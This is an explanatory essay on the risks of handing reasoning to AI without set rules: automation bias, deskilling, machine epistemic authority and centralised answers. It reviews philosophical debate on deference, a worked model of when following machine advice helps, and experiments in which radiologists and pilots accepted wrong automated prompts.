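# Handing reasoning to AI without structure: automation bias, loss of skill, machine authority and centralised knowledge

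## What unstructured delegation is and the four harms attributed to it

People delegate to AI when they let it do part of their reasoning or make a decision for them, for example by asking a chatbot to summarise a contract, choose between two suppliers or explain a test result. The delegation is unstructured when nobody has settled who judges, who checks, what evidence the system must show and when the person works alone. Critics attribute four harms to it: people accept wrong output, they lose skills or never gain them, they begin to treat the machine as the authority on what is true, and knowledge comes to pass through a few systems that each return a single answer. According to Computer Weekly, the International AI Safety Report of 2026 lists weakened critical thinking and a drift towards trusting automated output among the risks to human autonomy.

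### One recommendation, four harms

Suppose a junior analyst at an investment firm has to tell her manager by four o'clock whether to keep a holding in a mutual fund. She pastes the fund's figures into an AI assistant and asks for a recommendation. It writes four fluent paragraphs that conclude "hold", and she forwards them under her own name. This may turn out well. The assistant may be right, perhaps more often than she is, and she has an extra hour for other work.

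Suppose the fund raised its fees last month and the assistant's answer is based on the old ones. By forwarding the answer, she repeats the error. Researchers call this automation bias, which means giving machine output more weight than the available evidence warrants. *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (2026) links it to a drop in independent checking, especially when the task is demanding or the stakes are high. Acting on the wrong "hold" is a commission error. If the fund's manager also resigned last week and she missed the news because the assistant did not mention it, that is an omission error. Neither error proves bias by itself, since it can be reasonable to defer to a system with an excellent record even when it turns out to be wrong.

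If she works this way for two years, her skills may suffer. An analyst who could once rate a fund unaided but no longer can has been deskilled. Never-skilling describes one who came straight from university and never learned because the assistant did the practice tasks. In *AI as Teammate*, a paper on medical training, Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues (2026) add mis-skilling, in which a learner absorbs the machine's mistakes as sound practice. They acknowledge that the evidence is uneven, citing one direct clinical study for deskilling, one randomised trial for mis-skilling, and no direct evidence for never-skilling among clinical trainees.

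*Deskilling and upskilling with AI systems* (Crowston and Bolici) summarises a study by Kim and Kang (2024) of 97 mutual fund analysts, who write reports rating funds and explaining the ratings. Half of them had access to a proprietary algorithm that rated the fund and listed the factors behind its prediction. These analysts' recommendations improved in simple cases, but their explanations got worse, especially among junior analysts, whose reports became shorter and less coherent. Because the analysts had the algorithm available as they worked, the study does not show that anyone lost a skill, only that recommendations can improve while the analyst's grasp of the reasons for them gets worse.

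If the analyst's manager asks why the firm should hold, and the analyst can say only that the assistant recommended it, she has made the assistant an epistemic authority, a source whose word she takes as a reason to believe something instead of working it out herself. Everyone has such authorities and needs them. The worry is that a system can gain this authority by being fluent and always available, before anyone has checked whether it deserves it.

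The harms described so far can affect a single analyst, but centralisation requires many users. If analysts at forty firms ask the same assistant the same question, they may all get much the same answer, with the same omission. Such an assistant is an oracle-style system, meaning that it returns one synthesised answer where a search would return several sources to compare.

### Where the grouping comes from

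In *AI as Part of Self*, a position paper of May 2026, Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou name deskilling, automation bias, the transfer of epistemic authority and "oracle-style centralization of knowledge" as the risks of unstructured delegation. The list can be useful even to readers who reject the paper's larger thesis, which is that AI is becoming part of its users' own thinking, so safety has to come from designing the human and the machine as a pair.

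Gutoreva and colleagues do not object to delegation as such. People have always handed mental work to tools, which psychologists call cognitive offloading. The standard definition, from *Cognitive Offloading* (2016) by Evan Risko and Sam Gilbert, is the use of physical action to reduce the mental demands of a task. Their examples include tilting one's head to read a rotated picture and setting a phone reminder. The person who sets a reminder still decides what to do when it rings. Gutoreva and colleagues accept that such aids have mostly reorganised human thinking without damaging it. They see generative AI as different because it can search, filter, synthesise and explain in one step, and so takes over the work of judging evidence. In their view, the user is left with an explanation and no means of auditing it. The extreme case is what Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave call cognitive surrender,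 the adoption of an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny in place of one's own reasoning.

On this account, the missing structure is at fault. Deskilling happens when machines take over the evaluative part of a job and people develop no new practice to match.

Gutoreva and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has directly validated their framework, that making constructs such as "epistemic authority transfer" measurable "remains an open challenge", and that without experiments to isolate the effects, the framework describes but does not explain. They add that claims they developed with chatbots in mind may not hold for narrow tools or for agents that carry out long tasks by themselves. They do not mention that their glossary has no entry for unstructured delegation, or that the body of the paper contains only scattered requirements although the abstract refers to design principles. Unless someone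 specifies beforehand what counts as structure, a defender can blame any harm that occurs under a set of rules on inadequate rules, and no evidence could count against the claim that lack of structure causes the harm.

### What structure can consist of

The requirements Gutoreva and colleagues mention are justification, signalled uncertainty and a diversity of sources. In the analyst's case, the assistant would have had to give the figures behind its "hold" rating, mark the ones it was unsure of, and show two or three independent ratings beside its own. She could then have caught the outdated fee.

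A division of roles differs from other rules because it governs people as much as software. Tsim and colleagues describe one called SCAN, devised by two of them, which sorts a learner's tasks into four groups. In Substitute tasks, the AI does the work because the learner lacks the knowledge to do it. In Complement tasks, an expert and the AI each contribute something the other cannot. In Aid tasks, the AI supports a learner who still does the reasoning. Non-Negotiable tasks belong to the learner and human teachers alone. How a task is sorted depends on the person doing it. A senior resident who has seen hundreds of patients with chest pain may use AI to help list the possible causes, while a second-year student on the first day of an emergency rotation should not. The scheme is hard to apply, and the paper itself is inconsistent about beginners, since its example of a Substitute task is a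 first-week student who has AI draw up just such a list. The learner in a Substitute task also, by definition, cannot check the output.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, is mostly about networks of AI agents. It includes in delegation the transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability, along with clear roles and clear intent. Its most useful point here is that the level of control should depend on how easily a task can be verified and reversed. A formal proof is easy to verify and a drafted email is easy to undo, but a task that is hard to verify or impossible to reverse calls for tighter control. The analyst's memo, for example, can be corrected until someone acts on it by selling the holding.

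A rule can also concern timing. The analyst could write down her own rating before she opens the assistant, then compare the two. Designers call this kind of step a cognitive forcing function because it makes the user think before accepting AI output. Organisations can add their own measures. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics*, a 2026 training framework, lists several, including guidance on when staff should question or verify outputs, interfaces that discourage approval by default, and systems that do not penalise people for rejecting a suggestion.

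### Older versions of the worry

In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells how the inventor Theuth presented writing to the Egyptian king Thamus and promised that it would improve memory. The king expected it to weaken memory, because people who trusted in writing would stop practising, and to give them "the appearance of wisdom, not true wisdom". Socrates adds that a written text only repeats itself when questioned. Chatbots do reply, so that complaint fits them badly, but the king's point about practice still applies to them. However, few people now regret losing the feats of memory that writing made unnecessary, and a lost skill matters only where somebody still needs it.

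In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained how people lose skill when machines take over their work. She wrote about chemical plants and flight decks, where engineers automated normal running and left a human operator to watch the system and take over when it failed. Skill decays without use, so after long enough as a monitor, an expert may perform like a novice. An experienced operator changes a process with a few smooth adjustments, whereas an inexperienced one overshoots and makes it oscillate. Operators take over when something has gone wrong, which is when they need more skill than average. Knowledge fades in the same way, because people retrieve best what they use often. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on operators who had learned their skills through manual control, and that later generations would not have those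 skills.

Bainbridge thought monitoring was no easier. Even motivated people lose attention after about half an hour of watching a display where almost nothing happens. Worse, if engineers installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator has no standard for judging those decisions. She concluded that the monitor "has been given an impossible task". She recommended that operators take hands-on control for a short period in every shift or, failing that, practise on simulators. As a last irony, the most reliable systems might therefore need the most spending on human training.

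Bainbridge reasoned from earlier studies of operators and attention, and did not measure any loss of skill herself. Parts of her argument apply only loosely to the analyst, who does not watch a dial, has until four o'clock, and can check some answers far more easily than she could produce them. But the argument is a problem for the idea that the harm comes from a lack of structure. In the plants she described, everyone knew that the machine controlled and the human supervised, and this division of labour removed the practice that supervision depended on. Whether a settled rule protects skill therefore depends on what the rule is.

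Parasuraman and Riley (1997) distinguished misuse of automation from disuse. Misuse is overreliance, which leads to failures of monitoring and biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect of automation that would have helped, and false alarms commonly cause it. If a fault occurs in one hour out of a thousand, and an alarm catches every fault but also goes off in one per cent of fault-free hours, operators will hear about ten false alarms for every true one and will learn to ignore the alarm. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, give an example of each failure. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene when the automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost their benefits. Any remedy for overreliance that merely makes people suspicious risks causing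 more disuse.

Parasuraman and Riley also described abuse, in which designers and managers automate functions without regard for the effect on human performance, so that the human's role becomes a by-product. This is the closest earlier concept to unstructured delegation, but a person with an AI assistant can now automate her own work in this way, one request at a time.

### How the harms could feed one another

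Together, the harms suggest a loop. The analyst delegates, practises less and loses skill. She then catches fewer of the assistant's errors, so it looks more reliable than it is. She defers to it more readily and practises even less. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) applies Bainbridge's irony to AI agents in this way: sustained use wears down skills a person needs to oversee the agent.

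The best worked example predates chatbots. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, studied an accounting firm that had used specialised software for about seven years to calculate the depreciation of clients' assets and fill in the tax reports. The accountants stopped examining the reports, and one recalled tuning out during training because the software had already done the thinking. Managers saw good results and did not enforce the training. In 2015 the firm replaced the software with a system that lacked the function. Within months the tax agency and clients were asking about mismatched balance sheets. The old software had been making a correction that the accountants did not know about, and nobody had made it since the change. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues described this as two reinforcing loops, one involving the individual's complacency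 and the other the organisation's.

The case supports part of the chain. It links reliance to reduced checking and lost skill, but leaves open whether people who have lost skill then accept more errors. The old software worked, so the accountants did not lose their skill by accepting wrong answers, and the loss did no visible damage until management took the software away. The evidence also comes from one firm, and the researchers pieced the loops together from people's accounts. The case is evidence against any claim that the loss must be permanent, because the accountants' skills were clearly recovering by mid-2017, after compulsory training and much self-study.

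Other forces push against the loop. A user who catches a glaring mistake may trust the assistant less afterwards, and an assistant that improves leaves fewer errors to catch. Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026), in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, modelled the feedback between human and machine ability and found that the outcome depends on the coefficients. If AI weakens the contribution of reasoning to the growth of knowledge far enough, the stable healthy state disappears from the model. With other values, AI augments human ability. They present the feedback as a modelling hypothesis and note that the evidence so far is mostly short-term or correlational and does not establish a decline that persists once people work without the AI. The loop therefore remains a conjecture, and each link in it needs to be tested separately.

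### Kinds of evidence

The links between unstructured delegation and the harms attributed to it call for different kinds of study. Laboratory experimenters can measure how often people follow a machine's wrong advice by giving it to some participants and not to others. Their sessions are usually too short to show whether anyone loses a skill. Learning trials can test for this by letting some people practise with AI and then testing everyone without it, though they seldom follow anybody for years. Workplace observation covers longer periods and real stakes, but professionals rarely receive a tool at random, so a change in staff or caseload may account for an apparent effect of the machine.

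Chat records show what people ask AI systems and what answers they get, but usually not what they do with those answers. Surveys can cover habits and worries that the records miss, but they rely on people's judgement of their own thinking. An incident report can prove that a failure is possible and trace how it happened. It can't give a rate, because hardly anyone files a report when a check has worked. Arguments and formal models establish what would follow if certain assumptions held. Claims about centralisation rely heavily on them, because nobody can run a second society as a control. Tests of remedies bear most directly on the claim that the missing structure is at fault, because researchers can keep the AI the same and change only the rules for using it. Their findings apply to the particular rule they tested.

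## When it is reasonable to defer to a machine

Identifying a case of automation bias requires some view of how much weight the source deserves. Sometimes it deserves nearly all the weight. A patient who reads about heart valves for an evening and then overrules her cardiologist has probably made a mistake. Philosophers have a detailed defence of this kind of deference, and several have recently asked whether it extends to AI.

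### The case for letting the better source decide

The defence comes from the philosopher Linda Zagzebski's book *Epistemic Authority* (2012). *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* (Zagzebski, 2014) restates the argument and answers objections. The argument begins with self-trust. Nobody can show that their own faculties are reliable without using them, so everyone has to trust their own faculties to some degree. Other people have much the same faculties and may use them just as carefully, so trusting only oneself would be inconsistent. On any given subject, some other people will be better placed to find the truth.

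For the last step Zagzebski borrows from Joseph Raz, a philosopher of law and politics. Raz held that an authority normally earns its standing over a person if they would act better on their own reasons by following its directives than by trying to act on those reasons directly. Zagzebski applies this to belief: a source has authority for a person if they conscientiously judge that they are more likely to reach the truth by believing what it believes than by working the matter out themselves. The source's belief then replaces the person's other reasons on the question instead of being added to them, which Zagzebski calls pre-emption. Suppose a man thinks his rash is an allergy because he has changed soap, and a dermatologist tells him it is shingles. On this account he should stop counting the change of soap as a reason to think it is an allergy, even a weak one.

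Comparing track records shows why this is not excessive. In Raz's example of share trading, an adviser picks shares better than her client does. If the client follows her except when he feels strongly, his record will be worse than hers unless his strong feelings happen to coincide with her mistakes.

Zagzebski extends the idea to objects and accepts that a GPS system can be authoritative for a driver, though she thinks trust between persons gives human authority something extra. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, describes the full machine version, AI preemptionism, which holds that when a system reliably tracks the truth in a domain, its output should replace the user's own reasons. Lange rejects the view but grants its appeal. Fatigue and career concerns don't affect a narrow diagnostic system, and its developers can measure its accuracy on thousands of cases, which hardly anyone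 does for a human adviser.

Some philosophers doubt that Raz's argument about political authority also applies to belief, among them Sarah Wright (2016), in *Epistemic Authority, Epistemic Preemption, and the Intellectual Virtues*, and Arnon Keren (2014), in *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief*. Keren accepts pre-emption but rejects Zagzebski's justification for it. He points out that a shareholder can only sell or not sell, whereas a thinker can believe, disbelieve or suspend judgement, and by suspending judgement she at least avoids believing something false. She may therefore do better to suspend judgement in some cases where the expert disagrees with her. Zagzebski replies that the expert can suspend judgement too, and the follower should then do the same. But the expert reaches a verdict without knowing that this follower disagrees, and the disagreement may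 itself be a reason for doubt.

### Outrageous errors

Jennifer Lackey objects that pre-emption, in which an authority's word replaces all of a person's own reasons, leaves that person unable to notice when the authority says something outrageous. For example, a nurse who treated a dosing system as an authority in Zagzebski's sense would have no grounds left to question an instruction to give a newborn an adult's dose. Lackey (2016), in *To Preempt or Not to Preempt*, concludes that neither adding an authority's reasons to one's own nor replacing one's own with them works as a general policy.

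Defenders of pre-emption reply that an authority's word replaces only some of a person's own reasons. Jan Constantin and Thomas Grundmann let a person keep any reasons that bear on the credibility of the source. The nurse would set aside her own reasoning about the dose, but she could still consider that the system had been giving strange answers all week or that a second system disagreed. Hexsel, in *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior*, builds on their work to defend a narrower thesis, on which a layperson may rationally disagree with an authority only in a limited range of cases. This helps the nurse only if the absurd dose itself counts as evidence against the system. She can see that it is absurd only by consulting what she knows about doses, so she has to keep using some of her own reasons, at least to detect errors.

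Lange thinks the problem is worse with machines. A system with an excellent record starts to look infallible, and users may assume that it has already taken their reasons into account. Human experts hesitate and contradict themselves in ways that an outsider can notice, but an opaque system's wrong answers look just like its right ones. This describes an image classifier better than a chatbot, which can produce reasons and expressions of doubt on request. However, a chatbot's reasons can be fluent even when its conclusion is false.

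Lange's alternative is a "total evidence" view, on which the machine's output counts as one weighty reason among the user's others. In practice the user defers by default and withholds deference under any of four conditions:

- the question lies outside the domain in which someone has validated the system;
- there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors;
- a comparably reliable human or machine disagrees;
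- the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

The first three conditions concern the source, and a defender of limited pre-emption could accept them. Only the fourth allows the user's own evidence about the question to count. It applies to the analyst who knows that the fund's manager resigned last week and sees no mention of it in the assistant's four paragraphs. Lange concedes that few current AI systems would easily qualify for default deference, and gives rigorously validated medical imaging as an example of a use that comes close.

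### Choosing a source one cannot judge

All of this assumes that the person knows which sources are better than she is. In 2001 the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a novice could tell which of two disagreeing experts is better when she lacks the knowledge to assess what they say. He suggested five kinds of evidence she might use: the arguments each expert gives, the agreement of other experts, the verdict of people who assess experts, the experts' interests, and their track records. In *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, a master's thesis on AI and testimony, Bell (2026) describes a version of this problem that Rico Hauswald calls the "subject/2-AI" problem, in which a layperson has to choose between competing AI systems.

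Suppose two chatbots give a tenant opposite answers about whether he can break his lease. Both argue fluently, so the arguments help him little. A third chatbot that agrees with one of them may have learned from much the same text, and Goldman had already warned that extra experts add weight only if they reach their views with some independence. Gutoreva and colleagues stress source monitoring, the psychological term for how people keep track of where a claim came from and discount sources they distrust. A synthesised answer makes this harder because it gives people less information about where its claims came from.

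People also tend to favour machines from the start. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) cites a 1998 experiment in which 84 students rated identical reasoning as more objective and rational when they believed it came from an expert system rather than a human adviser.

The best of Goldman's five sources of evidence is the track record. A novice who can't follow the astronomy behind a predicted eclipse can still see whether it happens. An AI system's track record is easy to check, since anyone can put the same thousand questions to it and count the right answers. But a good overall score may not show that the system is reliable on the question at hand. A chatbot that scores highly on legal examinations may be unreliable on the housing law of one city. Keren makes this point about human experts in *Expert Authority and Its Assessment*, arguing that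 expertise covers a broad field whereas authority attaches to particular judgements, so a layperson who has correctly identified an expert may still be unable to tell which of the expert's judgements are authoritative.

The novice's problem was hard before AI, and people still consult doctors despite it. The problem does give them a reason to trust more tentatively, and to record the machine's answers to questions whose correct answers later become known.

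### True beliefs without understanding

Christoph Jäger's *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2016) argues against pre-emption in cases where a person and an authority agree. Suppose a student proves a theorem correctly and her professor tells her that it is true. If the professor's word replaces all her previous reasons, she should now believe the theorem on the professor's testimony and no longer on her own understanding of the proof.

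One answer is that the student can base her belief on the professor's word and still remember the proof. Zagzebski partly addresses the worry, since she holds that nobody can acquire moral understanding by testimony, although other people can help them towards it. How much the loss matters depends on what the person needs. A traveller who wants to know which platform her train leaves from needs only a true belief. The fund analysts in Kim and Kang's study needed more, because their job included explaining their ratings.

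People also need understanding to check answers, a use that the traveller's case hides. *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise*, a post on the academic blog Crooked Timber, argues that an answer is fragile if it arrives without steps that a skilled person can review. It adds that as AI solves the easier problems, people understand less of the surrounding subject, so the remaining answers get harder to check. Proof-checking software makes checking easier in mathematics, but few other fields have an equivalent.

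### Whether an authority must be answerable

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to ask when to defer to a machine, because only those who can be held to account can have authority. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, starts from the widely shared view that scientists must trust, and not just rely on, colleagues whose work they cannot check, and that trust is possible only between agents who are accountable for what they do. Opaque AI systems are not accountable, yet many fields now use them to produce knowledge. Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, concludes more bluntly that large language models cannot be epistemic authorities, because they can neither take responsibility nor be accountable.

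Hauswald had argued that AI systems can be authorities. According to Bell, he starts from what people actually defer to, finds that it already includes things without beliefs or testimony, and defines authority so that AI systems can count. Bell thinks redefinition settles little and would rather treat an AI as if it were a human testifier, checking in each case whether the two are alike in the ways that matter. Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024), in *Experts or Authorities?*, argue that AI systems lack the relation to understanding that expertise requires, but that a person who successfully appropriates such a system can form a hybrid with it that is both an expert and an authority. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, reply to another critic that people can treat AI as a possible source of authority without calling it an expert. Marchal, Chan and colleagues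 (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, a Google DeepMind paper, cite with approval the view that a system's outputs can be justified if the system reliably tracks the truth, even if it has no understanding of truth.

Much of this disagreement arises because accountability serves two purposes. First, it gives people a reason to trust an expert to take care, because she risks her reputation if she lies or guesses. Testing can give them a reason to trust a machine instead, as it does with a thermometer. Second, accountability ensures that somebody answers for an error and puts it right, as the analyst would have to answer to her manager if her "hold" lost a client money. No amount of testing does that. The objection is therefore weak against believing an accurate system, but much stronger against leaving a decision to it with no person responsible.

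### Weak and strong automation bias

If some deference is reasonable, it is harder to say which deference is bias. Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish a weak and a strong form of automation bias. In the weak form, a person follows the machine, or its silence, without consulting accessible evidence that contradicts it. In the strong form, they pay attention to that evidence but follow the machine anyway. Evidence counts as accessible only if someone with their training could recognise the contradiction with proper effort. If an impossible workload prevents them from looking, their error is not automation bias on this definition.

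Jovchevski and colleagues illustrate the weak form with a 2017 experiment by Lyell and colleagues, in which 120 final-year medical students prescribed drugs in a simulated system. In simple scenarios where the software's advice was wrong, commission errors rose by 65.8 per cent compared with students who had no advice, partly because students looked up less of the information that would have exposed the mistake. They illustrate the strong form with a study by Rosbach and colleagues (2025), in which 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with an AI tool. In 67 of 560 assisted estimates, the experts abandoned their own assessment for the tool's. The change improved 29 estimates and worsened 38, and Jovchevski and colleagues count the 38 as strong automation bias.

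Jovchevski and colleagues argue that trust is well calibrated when it matches what the system can do, whatever the user thinks of her own ability. So even if these experts doubted their own estimates and had found the tool reliable, their deference may not have been rational. The paper describes a loan officer who rates an applicant with irregular earnings as probably creditworthy, while an AI scoring system labels the applicant high-risk. The officer knows that the system's data contain few such earners, yet he defers because it has generally been reliable for him. His lack of confidence in his own view does not make that deference reasonable.

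The loan officer is a convincing case because he knows the machine is weak on this sort of applicant. The pathologists are less convincing because even sensible deference to a better source produces some harmful swaps. Chance could also easily produce a split of 38 to 29 if good and bad swaps were equally likely.

Better evidence comes from an experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues (2024), in which participants saw a partner's past choices and then decided whether to cooperate. Among those who had judged the partner very likely to let them down, 6 per cent cooperated without advice, and 44 per cent did when advice labelled as AI-generated encouraged them to. The same advice labelled as an expert's had no significant effect.

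Jovchevski and colleagues treat the weak form as negligence. They find the strong form more troubling in decisions about life, health or liberty, because the human decision-maker is there to judge the case. In their view, "the system is usually right" does not justify a particular decision to the person it harms. They accept that deference can be rational where machines reliably and significantly outperform people on tasks that people cannot verify in reasonable time. They also distinguish bias from self-protection. In one survey, many Canadian judges and lawyers doubted that risk-assessment tools predicted behaviour well, but preferred to use them because they reduced the personal and professional risk of their decisions.

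### What following the machine gains and costs

Suppose a person working alone gets 70 per cent of questions with two possible answers right, such as whether to keep a fund or sell it, and a machine gets 85 per cent right. If their errors are independent, the machine is no more or less likely to fail on the questions the person finds hard. Both are then right on 0.70 × 0.85 = 59.5 per cent of questions, only the machine on 25.5 per cent, only the person on 10.5 per cent, and neither on 4.5 per cent. They disagree when exactly one of them is right, which is 36 per cent of the time.

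Let *a* be the share of the machine's right advice that she follows when they disagree, and *b* the share of its wrong advice. Researchers can measure both. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), for example, takes the cases in which a participant's first decision differed from the machine's and calculates the acceptance rate separately for right and wrong advice. Her accuracy is

accuracy = 0.595 + 0.255*a* + 0.105(1 − *b*)

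If she always follows the machine, she gets 85 per cent. If she follows it half the time at random, she gets 77.5 per cent. If she follows all the right advice and none of the wrong, she gets 95.5 per cent. She can't get the remaining 4.5 per cent, because on those questions she and the machine agree on the wrong answer.

Raz's point about shares follows from the formula. A person who cannot tell good advice from bad follows both at the same rate, so *a* equals *b* and her accuracy is 0.70 + 0.15*a*, which rises the more she defers. Even if she weighs her own opinion correctly, she should give the machine's answer whenever they disagree, since it will be right in 25.5 of every 36 such cases, or 71 per cent.

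Her opinion is still worth having, though. The machine's answer is right 93 per cent of the time when she agrees with it and 71 per cent of the time when she doesn't. If she acts only when she is at least 80 per cent sure, she should act when they agree and look further when they disagree. If she simply replaces her own view with the machine's, she will be 85 per cent sure in both cases and won't know when to look further. This supports Keren's suggestion that disagreement with an expert can justify suspending judgement.

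To do better than always deferring, she must correct more of the machine's errors than she introduces, so 0.105(1 − *b*) must exceed 0.255(1 − *a*). She must therefore reject wrong advice at more than 2.4 times the rate at which she rejects right advice. If she rejects a fifth of the right advice, she must reject almost half of the wrong advice to break even. One can also apply this test to Shaw and Nave's experimental data.

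### Reliance loss and discrimination loss

How often a person follows a machine is a poor measure of how well she uses it. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives an example in which an AI is right two-thirds of the time and people follow it two-thirds of the time. Their accuracy is 100 per cent if they overrule it only when it is wrong, but 33.3 per cent if they overrule it only when it is right.

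Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, measure this as two separate losses. They define the reliance level as the probability that a person chooses the machine's answer when it differs from her own. Their benchmark is the expected score of a perfectly rational decision-maker who has the same information and must choose between the two answers. Their baseline is the score from always choosing the person's answer or always choosing the machine's, whichever is better on average. Reliance loss is how far the rational decision-maker would fall below the benchmark if she had to follow the machine as often as the real person does. Discrimination loss is the remaining gap between that score and the real person's, and it comes from following the machine on the wrong occasions.

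Suppose the person in the example follows 80 per cent of the machine's right advice and 60 per cent of its wrong advice. Her accuracy is 84.1 per cent, slightly lower than if she had always followed the machine. She follows it in 74 per cent of disagreements, while a perfect judge would follow it in 71 per cent and score 95.5 per cent. A perfect judge forced to follow it in 74 per cent would score 94.3 per cent. Her reliance loss is therefore 1.2 points and her discrimination loss is 10.2, so telling her to trust the machine less would address almost none of the problem.

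The example also shows a contradiction that Guo and colleagues find in earlier research. She seems to rely on the machine too little, because she scores below the machine alone, yet most of her lost accuracy comes from accepting wrong advice. The usual definition counts reliance as appropriate when a person accepts right advice and rejects wrong advice, which mixes up how far she trusts the machine in general with whether she can tell its good answers from its bad ones. Guo and colleagues suggest treating the two problems differently. Someone who misjudges the machine's accuracy may need to see its test results. Someone who knows its accuracy but does not process the case in front of her may need better incentives, a better display or a cognitive forcing function.

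The benchmark depends on the information available. If nothing in a case indicates which answer is right, even a rational decision-maker can do no better than always follow the machine, and the benchmark falls to 85 per cent. The person who follows it half the time at random then has a reliance loss of 7.5 points and no discrimination loss. She had no information for telling the machine's right answers from its wrong ones, so it would be unfair to blame her for missing its errors.

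### Better machines and shared errors

In the table, the person's accuracy stays at 70 per cent while the machine's improves. The last row keeps the machine at 85 per cent but no longer assumes that their errors are independent, and sets the share of questions both get wrong at 10 per cent instead of 4.5.

| Machine's accuracy | Only the machine right | Only the person right | Accuracy with perfect discrimination | How many times more readily she must reject wrong advice than right, to beat always following |
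|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 25.5% | 10.5% | 95.5% | 2.4 |
| 95% | 28.5% | 3.5% | 98.5% | 8.1 |
| 99% | 29.7% | 0.7% | 99.7% | 42.4 |
| 85%, shared errors | 20% | 5% | 90% | 4.0 |

As the machine improves, human judgement can add less, and it must be more accurate to add anything. With a machine that is right 99 per cent of the time, a person who wrongly overrules it in one disagreement out of fifty must catch about 85 per cent of its errors to do as well as the machine alone. Common measures of overreliance can also mislead as machines improve. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of such measures, gives one that divides the number of right first answers changed to wrong ones by the number of disagreements. For the person who follows 80 per cent of right advice and 60 per cent of wrong advice, this measure falls from 17.5 to 6.6 per cent when the machine's accuracy rises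 from 85 to 95 per cent, although she behaves as before.

Errors that the person and the machine share also reduce what she can add. In the last row, always following the machine still yields 85 per cent, but a perfect judge can now reach only 90. Their agreement is weaker evidence too, because the answers they agree on are right 87 per cent of the time instead of 93. If she gets wrong every question the machine gets wrong, her judgement can add nothing. This could happen to an analyst who learned the business from the assistant she is supposed to check.

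Even when a machine is more accurate than a person, two other considerations could make it unwise to defer. The first is how much harm each kind of mistake does. If following a wrong recommendation does twenty times as much damage as rejecting a right one, the person would do better to always ignore a machine that is right 95 per cent of the time than to always follow it. The second is the person's future skill. Suppose she always follows a machine that is right 85 per cent of the time, and over the years her unaided accuracy falls from 70 to 60 per cent. Her results will stay at 85 per cent, so nobody looking at them will see the decline until she has to work without the machine.

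## Laboratory experiments on following wrong machine advice

In the 1990s the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka and their colleagues ran flight-simulator experiments. The participants, some of them professional pilots, had an automated aid that was usually right. Occasionally it failed to warn of a problem that the other instruments showed, or recommended an action that those instruments contradicted. Many participants missed the problems, which Mosier and Skitka called errors of omission, and many carried out the wrong recommendations, which they called errors of commission. Both terms are still in use. For example, van Zyl (2026) applies them to clinicians in *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*.

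In a simulator, the experimenters know which advice is wrong and that the participants could find out. Most later experiments work in much the same way. Researchers plant errors in a machine's advice and count how often people accept them.

### Radiologists with wrong and missing prompts

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to place 50 mammograms in BI-RADS categories, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested category. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a newly developed AI system, but the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next forty were wrong.

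Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category for 79.7 per cent of the mammograms when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. Accuracy fell from 81.3 to 24.8 per cent for moderately experienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent for very experienced ones. These falls probably overstate the harm from wrong suggestions. Every image came with a suggestion, so the radiologists' unaided accuracy is unknown. If the inexperienced ones would have got 60 per cent right alone, about a third of their 60-point gap would be help from right suggestions and two-thirds harm from wrong ones.

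*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) reports a smaller experiment that does have an unaided baseline. Nine readers looked for aneurysms in 20 brain scans, once with AI and once without. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there, inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI and 7 of 30 with it. Readers with moderate experience went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. Long experience seems to have protected readers completely here, though with 30 readings per group the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

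Both of these experiments tested false or misleading prompts. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) also tested missing ones. Ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms unaided while a camera tracked their eyes. Six weeks later they read the same 60 with a commercial AI system that marks suspicious regions. The set included 14 cancers that the AI had failed to mark. On these, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71 per cent unaided, or about ten cancers, to 39 per cent with the AI, or about five or six. They also looked around slightly less, making 0.44 fixations per second with the AI against 0.47 without it.

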